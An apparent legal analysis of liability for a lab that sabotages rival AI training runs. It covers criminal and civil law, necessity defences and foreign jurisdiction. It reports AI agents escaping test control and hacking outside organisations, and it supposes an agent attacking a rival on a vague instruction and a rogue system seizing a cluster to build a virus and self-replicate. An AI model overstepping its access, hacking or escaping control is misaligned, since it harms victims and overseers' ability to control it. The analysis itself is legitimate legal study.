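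Only individuals can go to prison, and the engineer who carried out the attack would face the most direct charges. Anyone who ordered, paid for or knowingly helped with it is guilty of the same crime. An executive who suspected the plan and deliberately avoided learning about it could be guilty too, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. An executive who was only careless would usually not be criminally liable. In a few fields, such as food and drugs, federal law makes senior managers criminally responsible for violations they should have prevented, but computer crime is not one of those fields.

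Two cases between competitors suggest what might happen:

- Chris Correa, scouting director of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, repeatedly entered the Houston Astros' private database of players. In 2016 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors did not charge the Cardinals.
- Ticketmaster used a former employee of a rival ticket seller to get into the rival's systems. In 2020 it agreed to pay a $10 million fine in a deal that let it avoid conviction, and one of its managers pleaded guilty.

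If company A's sabotage cost its rival B $400 million, the maximum fine could reach twice that, or $800 million, which A could pay from a few days' revenue. The court could also order A to repay B in full, and federal agencies could stop buying from A. Prison sentences for its executives would be harder for A to accept as a consequence of preventing a disaster. A might argue that it acted out of necessity, but courts have seldom accepted that defence from people who chose to break the law because of a danger that others disputed.

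### When an AI agent carries out the attack

If A's engineer told an AI agent to corrupt B's model, the law would treat the agent as a tool. The engineer would have sent the commands through it and intended the result, so a court would not need to consider the agent's state of mind.

An executive might be less explicit and tell an AI agent with broad access only that B must not finish its model before June. If the agent then attacked B, the executive would claim to have expected lawful tactics, such as a marketing campaign. A jury could infer intent from the agent's behavior in earlier tests, the removal of its safeguards, or the executive's failure to stop the attack after hearing about it. This case would be much easier to prove than one in which nobody wanted to harm the victim, because the executive wanted to stop B.

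Cases of the second kind multiplied in 2026, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) collects legal opinions on them. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, but no human at the labs had told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's breaches, they would read like an indictment with a confession.

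Ohm's substitution of an employee for the AI agent is a good argument for changing the law, but it adds the intent that the prosecution lacks. When an employee breaks into a computer, a court can attribute the employee's intentions to the company, but no court has held that an AI agent has intentions in that sense. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues instead that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim that it did not know what its agents might do.

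The strength of that argument depends on how often the agents escape. If 80 escapes came from 100 tests, the company would have expected each new test to end in an escape. If they came from 100,000 tests, it knew of a risk of less than one in a thousand per test, which looks more like recklessness than knowledge. Recklessness is not enough under the CFAA unless somebody first broke in intentionally.

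Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed closing this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. State attorneys general could sue to stop them. A could be guilty under the bill without proof that it wanted its agent to attack B. The bill may not pass, because Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

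### The legal aftermath of the 2026 breaches

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. The FBI already knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters. Later disclosures included a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Investigations and lawsuits followed quickly:

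- In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.
- On 9 September members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman for answers, as Clough (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, reported.
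- On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco.
- On 30 September California served its own subpoena. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders supervised it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI.

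These are all civil or political proceedings. No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff with a crime.

LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without authorization, and does not ask for damages. It relies on California's anti-hacking law and on AB 316, a state law that prevents a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm by itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). AB 316 removes one defense but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST must also show that the breach caused it a loss, and says it had to divert staff and money to respond.

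California's case rests mainly on carelessness and deception. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Those facts hurt OpenAI in a civil case, but in a criminal case under the CFAA they would support its defence that nobody there knew what the agents were doing.

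OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If the court counted each incident once, the penalties would total about $400,000, but it could also count misleading statements to customers separately. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and an order to change its practices, which could cost far more. OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California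 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported, and Meta has acknowledged that its systems hacked into places they should not have. Johnson says Google's models have carried out such hacks too. A misconfigured test suggests a mistake rather than a plan, and none of these disclosures describes an employee who wanted the victim harmed.

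That would separate A from all of them. If A claimed that another escaped agent had attacked B, investigators would ask why the agent had chosen A's main competitor. A's records about the danger of B's model would be evidence of a motive, and lying to federal investigators would be another crime.

### Hacking back against a rival's agents

If B's agents escape and attack A's servers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, A may block them, disconnect its own machines, preserve the evidence and call the FBI. But if A's engineers enter B's cluster to shut the agents down, they are intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The CFAA has an exception for lawful government investigations but none for self-defence, and no court has clearly accepted ordinary self-defence as an excuse for hacking back.

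The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies use defensive measures on their own systems, or on others' with consent, but excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm anyone else's systems. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some victims to enter an attacker's network to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, but neither passed. One objection was that attackers often work through other people's computers, so a victim who strikes back may damage an innocent party's systems, such as a hospital's.

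Prosecutors might decline to charge A for cutting off an attack in progress, especially if it did no other damage. They would have less sympathy if A also deleted B's weights, because that would keep harming B after the attack had stopped. A court order is safer. In 2010 Microsoft disrupted a network of hijacked computers without breaking into anyone's system, by persuading a federal judge to have 277 internet domains cut off.

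### Giving false answers to a rival that copies a model

If C is training its model on A's answers, A could detect C's accounts and send them subtly wrong answers. This would make C's model worse without anyone at A entering C's computers. The intentional damage offence covers sending "information" as well as code, so prosecutors could argue that A deliberately impaired C's system. A would reply that C asked for the answers and chose to train on them, in breach of A's terms.

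No court has decided a case like this, and the nearest examples involve hidden code. In 1996 a federal judge in California let a CFAA claim proceed against a software supplier whose update contained a concealed instruction to disable the customer's program. The customer had agreed to the update but not to the hidden instruction. A wrong answer is different because it does nothing until C decides to use it. That difference would help A less the more carefully it had designed its errors to ruin C's next model.

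If A took C's subscription fees while secretly supplying answers it knew to be false, prosecutors could also call that wire fraud. C's own breach of contract would not excuse A's conduct. A might flag the wrong account, such as one belonging to a medical researcher who then acts on the false answers.

A's legal position would be much stronger if it closed the accounts, openly supplied a weaker model or added harmless markers that show up in a copy. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to catch competitors who copy their maps. A marker would help A prove the copying in court, though it would not slow C down.

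## Civil suits by the rival and the defence of preventing a catastrophe

Even if prosecutors left A alone, B could still sue. Besides its antitrust and CFAA claims, B could bring state tort claims, which do not depend on A's market share. California law would often apply, because most of the leading American labs have their headquarters there.

### Interference with contracts and business

California recognizes two interference torts. The first protects B's existing contracts. Under the Supreme Court of California's *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), B must prove that it had a valid contract with somebody else, that A knew about it and deliberately set out to disrupt it, and that the disruption happened and caused a loss. The second, interference with prospective economic advantage, protects business that B could reasonably expect but had no contract for. For this tort, B must also prove that A's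 conduct was independently wrongful, meaning that some other rule of law forbade it.

This extra requirement comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Della Penna v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* (1995). Della Penna bought new Lexus cars from American dealers and exported them to Japan for resale. Toyota wanted the cars to stay in the United States, so it sent its dealers a list of "offenders" and warned that dealers who did business with them could lose part of their supply. Della Penna could no longer get cars from his sources, so he sued, and he lost. The court held that he had to show that Toyota's conduct was wrong by some measure other than the interference itself. Under the old rule, a plaintiff had to show little more than a deliberate act and a loss, which critics said exposed ordinary competition to expensive lawsuits.

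Reeves applied the same requirement to employees who are free to leave at any time, and in 2020 the court extended it to business contracts that either side may end at will. The requirement also fits an older rule, the competitor's privilege, which lets a company win staff and customers from a rival by ordinary means such as higher pay or lower prices.

### Staff, suppliers and warnings

A could therefore hire B's researchers with little legal risk. Hiring 200 of them at $5 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year and could cripple B's training program. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so B could do little except raise its own offers. A would face more legal risk if it hired the researchers and gave them nothing to do. A federal appeals court said in 1990 that hiring people only to deny them to a competitor can violate antitrust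 law, and such a violation would also count as the independent wrong.

The two lawyers in Reeves lost because of how they left their firm. They printed out confidential details of 2,200 clients and recruited colleagues on the evening they resigned, and one of them erased files from the firm's server. The firm lost nine employees within 60 days and 144 clients within a year, and the lawyers had to pay $150,000, the maximum the two sides had agreed a judge could award. If A's new hires brought B's training code with them, B could sue A for misappropriating trade secrets. Under federal law, B could recover its losses and A's gains, and a court could add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Uber settled a similar case in 2018 by giving Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, shares worth about $245 million.

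Pressuring suppliers is riskier for A when B has a fixed-term contract. Suppose a data-centre operator has promised B capacity for two more years at $1 billion a year, and A persuades it to break the contract. If B has to pay $1.3 billion a year elsewhere, it loses $600 million. B can sue the operator for breach and A for interference, without having to show that A committed an independent wrong. If the operator was free to end the contract at any time, B would have to show such a wrong, for example an illegal exclusive contract.

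A's concern about safety could help it here. The Supreme Court of California said in 1941 that a person may be justified in inducing a breach if carrying out the contract would injure health or safety. Antitrust law is much less favourable to A, since the engineers' society could not argue under it that competition was dangerous. But the 1941 decision also held that a company's wish to win business does not justify inducing a breach, and A would gain customers if B lost its data centre. A would also have to convince the court that the danger was real.

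True warnings are the safest of the three. A can publish evidence that B's model escaped from a test, even if B loses all its customers as a result, because truth defeats a claim for defamation or disparaging a product. A prediction such as "this system will probably escape within a year" is closer to an opinion. In 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed a case between two makers of lung treatments for premature babies. It treated contested conclusions in a scientific article much like opinions, as long as the data were not made up.

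But if A makes a false statement of fact in an advertisement, federal law lets B recover up to three times its losses without proving that A knew the statement was false. California lets courts dismiss weak lawsuits over public debate early, but this procedure excludes many statements that a company makes to customers about a competitor's product. A should therefore publish its evidence in a technical report and keep it out of sales presentations.

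### Damaging or copying B's systems

Trespass to chattels is the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, and California courts have applied it to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to thousands of its employees. The Supreme Court of California held that the tort requires an injury to the property or to the owner's legal interest in it. Intel lost because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor kept anyone from using them.

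Corrupting B's model would easily meet this test, but copying it might not. The law firm Severson & Werson summarizes a case in which intruders copied private legal and medical files. The trespass claim failed because the files were intact and their owners could still use them. B would have to rely on trade-secret law and the anti-hacking statutes against an intruder who only wanted to study its system.

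B might also have to establish who did the hacking. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a case about Perplexity's browser agent, which shopped on Amazon for users. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, partly because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. If a customer of A's sent an agent into B's cluster, A could cite this decision. The decision would not help A if its own engineer instructed the agent, since the engineer would then be the user.

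### Punitive damages

A jury in California may add punitive damages if B shows by clear and convincing evidence that A acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The judge in Reeves refused to award them because he thought the two lawyers had acted out of immaturity and a wish to get rich quickly. California's statute defines malice to include conduct intended to injure the plaintiff. A's executives would meet that definition even if they bore B no ill will, because their aim would be to destroy B's model. A owes punitive damages only if a senior manager approved the act or was personally at fault, so sabotage by a few researchers acting in secret might not make A liable for them.

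The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and that when the loss is large, they may have to be no greater than the loss itself. If the company ruined a rival's training run that cost $400 million, total damages could be $800 million if punitive damages equaled the loss, or $4 billion if they were nine times the loss.

### What the necessity defence requires

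A's best hope of escaping both punishment and payment would be to plead necessity. For criminal cases, United States v. Schoon, a Ninth Circuit decision of 1991, gives four requirements:

1. The defendant faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. The defendant acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. The defendant reasonably expected the act to prevent that harm directly.
4. There was no legal alternative.

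California also requires that the defendant not have substantially contributed to the emergency. A defendant who cannot offer evidence on every element may not be allowed to argue necessity to the jury.

Schoon and about thirty other people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and chanted against American spending in El Salvador. The court held that necessity can never excuse "indirect civil disobedience", in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. It reasoned that such acts are unlikely to end the harm and that protesters can always petition Congress instead. Sabotage by A would differ because it would aim to stop the harm directly. A would have a stronger case than the protesters on the third requirement, but it would also do much more damage.

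In United States v. Bailey (1980), prisoners who had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C. said they had fled beatings, threats and fires. They had stayed free for one to three and a half months. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had offered no adequate evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the immediate danger had passed. By the same reasoning, A would have to end its interference as soon as the danger was over and probably report itself to the authorities. Keeping B offline for another year, or keeping a copy of B's weights, would undermine the defence.

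The Court cast doubt on the whole necessity defence in United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative (2001). The cooperative supplied marijuana to seriously ill patients and claimed medical necessity. The Court said that Congress had already weighed the medical benefits when it wrote the drug laws, and that it was an open question whether federal judges may recognize a necessity defence that no statute provides. Prosecutors could argue that Congress made a similar choice when it gave the CFAA no exception for private rescuers. A could answer that Congress had ordinary hacking in mind and never considered break-ins meant to prevent mass death.

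The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that influenced the criminal laws of many states, is more favorable to A. The defendant must have believed the act was necessary, but the harm need not be imminent. A could argue that it had to act in March because B's system would be beyond anyone's control by December. But the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which evil is greater. A defendant who was reckless or negligent in judging the need to act can still be guilty of crimes that require only recklessness or negligence.

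### The Stop AI trial and the climate cases

An American jury has already heard a necessity defence of this kind in a case about AI. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on advanced AI, chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but the court cancelled the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

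The jury found her guilty on all four counts in June 2026, although Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a sentence of 14 days, of which she would serve seven. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected her necessity argument, and NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes one of her supporters saying the same. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which requirement of the defence she failed to meet.

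The defendant would have had difficulty proving that she had no lawful alternative. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Chaining an office door on a Saturday was also unlikely to slow OpenAI's research. A jury that doubted her on either point could have convicted her even if it believed everything Russell said about AI.

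Climate protesters have had mixed results with the same defence. In 2016 Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State. The trial judge did not let him argue necessity, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because the jury should have heard the argument. Ward said that decades of lawful campaigning had failed, and the court thought a jury could decide whether he had any reasonable legal alternative left. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court also sided with a minister who had blocked coal and oil trains. These decisions would help A more than Schoon would, especially if A had spent months warning officials who did nothing. But they only let a defendant argue necessity to a jury, and they do not bind federal courts.

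English judges often don't let juries consider this defence. In a trial over a plan by the climate group Just Stop Oil to disrupt flights at Manchester airport, the judge withdrew the defences of necessity and reasonable excuse, and withdrew self-defence from one defendant because there was no immediate threat, according to The Canary, which is sympathetic to the protesters. In an earlier case about drones near Heathrow, the judge also ruled out any defence based on preventing a greater harm (Real Media's *Heathrow Pause verdict*).

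English law also has a defence for people who damage property in the honest belief that the owner would have consented had the owner known the circumstances. A might say that B's owners would have agreed to lose a model if they had known it would kill them. The Court of Appeal greatly narrowed this defence in 2024 by holding that a protester's reasons and beliefs about climate change are not part of the circumstances of the damage. In September 2026 a judge in Oxford ruled out the defence for two people who had sprayed paint on a university building, according to Just Stop Oil (2026).

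A jury can still acquit. In November 2026 a London jury cleared five activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters (Extinction Rebellion UK, *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”*, 2026). The acquittal does not show that the jurors accepted danger as an excuse. A's executives would take a large risk by relying on jury sympathy, since jurors may feel less of it for a company that profits from the damage.

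### Necessity in civil suits, and who pays

Tort law is more willing than criminal law to excuse damage in an emergency, but it sometimes makes the rescuer pay for it. Three old cases set out the rules:

- In Ploof v. Putnam (Vermont, 1908), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock. The owner's employee untied it, the boat was wrecked and the family were hurt. The court held that necessity gave them a right to use the dock, so the owner could be liable for casting them off.
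- In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation (Minnesota, 1910), a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves drove the ship against the dock and caused $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, and made the shipowner pay anyway.
- In Surocco v. Geary (California, 1853), the chief magistrate of San Francisco had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading through the city. The owners wanted compensation for goods they could have saved. They got nothing, because the destruction was necessary to protect the public.

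Lawyers call the first two cases private necessity and the third public necessity. If A entered B's cluster to save its own servers from B's agents, it would, like the shipowner, owe B for any damage. If A acted to save the public, it could claim that, like Geary, it owed nothing. Geary was a public official, but the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, extends the privilege to anyone who reasonably believes that destroying property is necessary to avert an imminent public disaster. The court in Surocco said that the necessity must be clear and that people who destroy property without it are liable.

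These privileges are defences to torts such as trespass. No court seems to have decided whether they also defeat a claim under the CFAA, so B would probably put that claim first. A criminal conviction would weaken A's position in the civil case, because courts usually do not let a convicted defendant dispute the same facts again.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Suppose first that A has weak evidence. Its researchers have tested A's own models and studied a leaked description of B's training plan. They conclude that B's system has a 10 percent chance of escaping and killing people on a vast scale in about ten months. B's scientists disagree. A tells nobody, breaks into B's cluster and deletes the half-finished model.

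In the second case, an engineer at B sends A records showing that B's system has taken control of part of the cluster, designed a lethal virus and begun ordering the materials to make it. The system will be able to copy itself to thousands of outside computers within hours. B's managers refuse to shut it down. A calls the FBI and the Commerce Department, but neither can get a court order before morning. A's engineers break in, cut the cluster's outside connections and give everything they have to the FBI. B regains control after two days and has lost $3 million.

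| Requirement | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser evil | Met on A's figures, which B disputes | Very probably met |
| Imminent harm | Not met, since the danger is ten months away | Met |
| Act prevents the harm | Doubtful, since B may have backups and C carries on | Met if no copy has already escaped |
| No lawful alternative | Not met, since A told nobody | Probably met |
| A did not help cause the emergency | Disputed | Disputed |
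| Interference stops when the danger does | Not met, since A deleted the model | Met |

The lesser-evil requirement does little to restrain A. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths. Preventing them by destroying a $400 million model would cost $50,000 per life, while American regulators are willing to impose safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved. Advocates of pivotal acts find this kind of arithmetic persuasive, but a court that accepted it would have to excuse almost anyone who sincerely feared extinction. Judges therefore have good reason to be strict about imminence and lawful alternatives.

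In the weak case, A had ten months to use lawful means. It could have published its evidence, gone to the Commerce Department or sued. Officials can act quickly when they want to, as when Anthropic had to suspend its models in June 2026. Courts are slower. Florida's September motion against OpenAI was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A could cite this delay to argue that lawful means would have failed, but it never tried them.

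A would also want to use its rivals' warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and reports Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes. Neither statement is about B's system, and B could quote A's executives in response. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the nonprofits' case against five labs, refers to reports of thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which AI models acted without human control. These reports would help A show that systems escape human control, but B would point out that none of these events had caused a catastrophe.

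A judge might not let a jury hear much of this evidence. In April 2026 the federal judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI told lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026)). That case was about how OpenAI had treated its founding promises, so the danger of AI was a side issue. The danger would be central to a necessity defence, but A would first have to offer enough evidence on the defence's other requirements.

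In the strong case, the best proof that B's system is about to escape may be that part of it already has, in which case cutting off B's cluster would not prevent the disaster. A would have to act in the short period after the danger became clear and before it spread. A would also need an engineer at B to send it the records, because otherwise it would have only its own predictions.

California's rule about contributing to the emergency could hurt A in both cases. A's lead may have pushed B to hurry, and B may have built its system with methods that A published. A could reply that B chose on its own to ignore the danger. No court has applied the rule to competitors in a race. A's emails about beating B to the next model would be evidence against A.

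The amount A owes also depends on how strong the evidence is. With weak evidence, a court would probably find no privilege, so A would owe B the $400 million and perhaps punitive damages. With strong evidence, A would owe nothing if the court accepted public necessity, or $3 million if it treated the case like that of the damaged dock.

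## Disrupting an AI program in another country

Sabotaging C's training run in China would break the laws of at least two countries, and China might blame the United States for it. Some of A's staff might favour sabotage anyway, because American courts have no practical way to stop the run. They might also think C is a safer target than B, because few officials in Washington would regret the failure of a Chinese model.

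### Hacking a foreign computer from the United States

The CFAA applies to A's engineers in California even if the computer they damage is in China. This used to be uncertain because the 1996 definition of a protected computer did not explicitly cover attacks from the United States on systems abroad, as *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, explains. In 2001 Congress added foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. C earns $1 billion a year from American customers, so the machines that serve them clearly qualify. A could argue that a separate training cluster does not, but prosecutors would answer that it produces the models C sells in America.

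In *“Hacktivists” and the Ukraine-Russia Conflict* (2022), the Congressional Research Service considered a similar question after Ukraine invited volunteers around the world to hack Russian targets. It found that the CFAA could apply to volunteers in the United States, but that it was unclear whether the Justice Department would prosecute them. It also doubted that Russia would help, or even admit that the attacks had happened. C might likewise prefer to hide a breach. Even if one administration chose not to prosecute A's engineers, the next one could usually still charge them for up to five years after the attack.

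C could also sue A in an American court. The Irish airline Ryanair sued Expedia there, accusing it of using Ryanair's website in ways the site's terms prohibited. According to Orrick's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 (“CFAA”)* (2018), a court in Washington State held that the CFAA applies abroad because its definition of a protected computer includes foreign ones.

American courts have also applied the CFAA to people who acted from abroad. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut held that it could try a defendant who had been at a computer in Russia the whole time, because the harm occurred in the United States. The American government could hardly object if China claimed jurisdiction over A's engineers for the same reason.

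### Chinese, European and British law

The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives China jurisdiction over a crime if either the act or its consequences occur there. A company that commits a crime pays a fine, and the managers responsible also face punishment. A trial in America would not prevent a second one in China, although the Chinese court could reduce the sentence if the defendant had already served one.

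Two articles of this law matter most. Article 285 punishes intrusion alone into computer systems in the fields of state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology with up to three years in prison, according to China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). A frontier AI cluster might well count as advanced technology. Article 286 covers anyone who disables a computer system by deleting or altering its functions. The sentence is up to five years if the consequences are serious and at least five if they are especially serious, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Database of Legislation*. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court set the threshold for "especially serious" at a loss of 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. C would lose more than that within minutes of A corrupting its training run.

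Chinese law also has a necessity defence in Article 21, which excuses a person who causes harm because there was no other way to avert a present danger, including one to the public. The weak-evidence case would probably fail here too, since a disaster ten months away would hardly count as a present danger.

China could punish A without a criminal trial. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze a foreign company's assets in China, refuse visas to its managers and forbid Chinese firms to deal with it. China passed the law mainly to answer foreign sanctions, but it also covers companies that endanger Chinese sovereignty, security or development interests. China also has an "unreliable entity list" that serves a similar purpose. The commerce ministry added Illumina, an American maker of gene sequencers, in February 2025 and banned it from exporting them to China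 a month later. American labs sell little in China, so A might lose less than Illumina did, but its hardware suppliers, some of which have factories there, could lose a great deal.

A foreign government can detain A's employees more easily than it can seize A's money. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Within days China detained two Canadians who had nothing to do with her case, and it held them for more than 1,000 days, until she went home. Employees of A who travel to China for a conference or to visit relatives could similarly be detained over a decision that its executives made in California.

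If A attacked a lab in Europe instead, it would face milder sentences but would be much more likely to serve them. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires every member state to punish illegal access and interference with data, including attacks from abroad on computers in its territory.

| Location of the damaged cluster | Main law | Maximum sentence for serious damage | Extradition from the United States |
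|---|---|---|---|
| China | Criminal Law, Article 286 | 15 years | No treaty |
| EU country | National law under the 2013 directive | At least 5 years | Treaties with all members |
| Britain | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | 14 years, or life if the attack endangers lives or national security | Treaty signed in 2003 |

A company may train its models on computers in another country. Chinese developers have rented computing power in Malaysia, which has its own computer-crime statute and an extradition treaty with the United States. A's lawyers would need to know where C's model was training to say whose law the attack would break.

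### Extradition and the cybercrime treaties

The United States extradites its own citizens, so an American engineer at A who wrecked a training run in Paris could end up in a French prison. An American engineer who wrecked one of C's training runs would be fairly safe from extradition while in the United States.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined, makes cooperation with Europe easier. Its members must criminalize unauthorized access and interference with data, and help each other preserve and collect electronic evidence. They may treat the convention as a basis for extradition. China has not joined it.

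China, Britain and the EU signed the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on the day it opened, 25 October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatures and three ratifications in early December 2026. The United States had not signed.

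Even if the convention were in force, it would not oblige the United States to extradite anyone. A's staff would be at risk in other countries. Azerbaijan, one of the three countries that have ratified the convention, declared that it will use it as a legal basis for extradition to other members. If China ratified too, an engineer who had attacked C would risk extradition to China even when changing planes in Azerbaijan.

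Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) points out that the convention is neutral about technology, so a crime committed with AI already counts if it meets the ordinary definition. China has nevertheless proposed an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia wants a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. Clauses this broad might apply if A gave C false answers to spoil a copied model, a tactic whose legality under American law is unclear. The EU, Britain and Norway want evidence of a gap in existing law before they accept new offences.

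### The Neutrality Act

An older American law, the Neutrality Act of 1794, deals specifically with private attacks on other countries. Congress passed it in response to the French envoy Genêt, who in 1793 commissioned ships in American ports to attack British ones while George Washington was trying to keep the country neutral in the war between France and Britain. Kainz (2024), in *Americans in Ukraine*, describes the act as the first national law against private expeditions by a country's citizens against a foreign state.

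Under the modern version of the Neutrality Act, a person in the United States may not begin, finance, equip or join a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" against a country with which the United States is at peace. The maximum sentence is three years, according to Counsel Stack's *Expedition against friendly nation*. The law still applies to China despite the economic rivalry, since *The Neutrality Act*, a study in a military archive, takes "at peace" to mean that there is no declared war and no open military action. Prosecutors still use the law. After a failed coup in The Gambia in December 2014, several Americans and US residents pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate it, and a Texas businessman who had helped finance the plot went to prison for a year and a day.

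It is doubtful whether hacking is a "military expedition". In Wiborg v. United States (1896), a case about a steamer that carried armed men to a rebellion in Cuba, the Supreme Court described an expedition as a voyage by a body of men with the character of soldiers. The Congressional Research Service found no case that applied the provision to hackers and thought that a purely digital attack was unlikely to violate it under that definition. It noted that courts could revisit the definition and Congress could extend it to cyber operations. If A sent armed drones or a team with explosives to C's data centre, its conduct would be much closer to that of the Gambian plotters.

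A neighbouring section of the criminal code is a bigger threat to A. It punishes conspiracies in the United States to destroy a foreign public utility, or property belonging to a foreign government at peace with the United States, with up to 25 years in prison. It would cover a plan to cut power to C's cluster by damaging the local electricity supply. It might also cover a plan to attack a data centre belonging to a Chinese state-owned telephone company, though A would dispute whether such a company's property is the government's.

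The Neutrality Act does not apply to officials doing their jobs, according to the Department of Justice's *Application of the Neutrality Act to Official Government Activities*. If an American intelligence officer and an engineer at A took part in the same kind of operation against C, only the engineer would risk prosecution under the Act.

### When a state answers for a company

International law mostly binds states, so China's legal complaint against the United States would depend on whether A's act counted as an act of the United States. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under them, a state is not ordinarily responsible for the conduct of private people, but it is if it instructed, directed or controlled them, if its law gave them governmental powers, or if it later adopted the conduct as its own.

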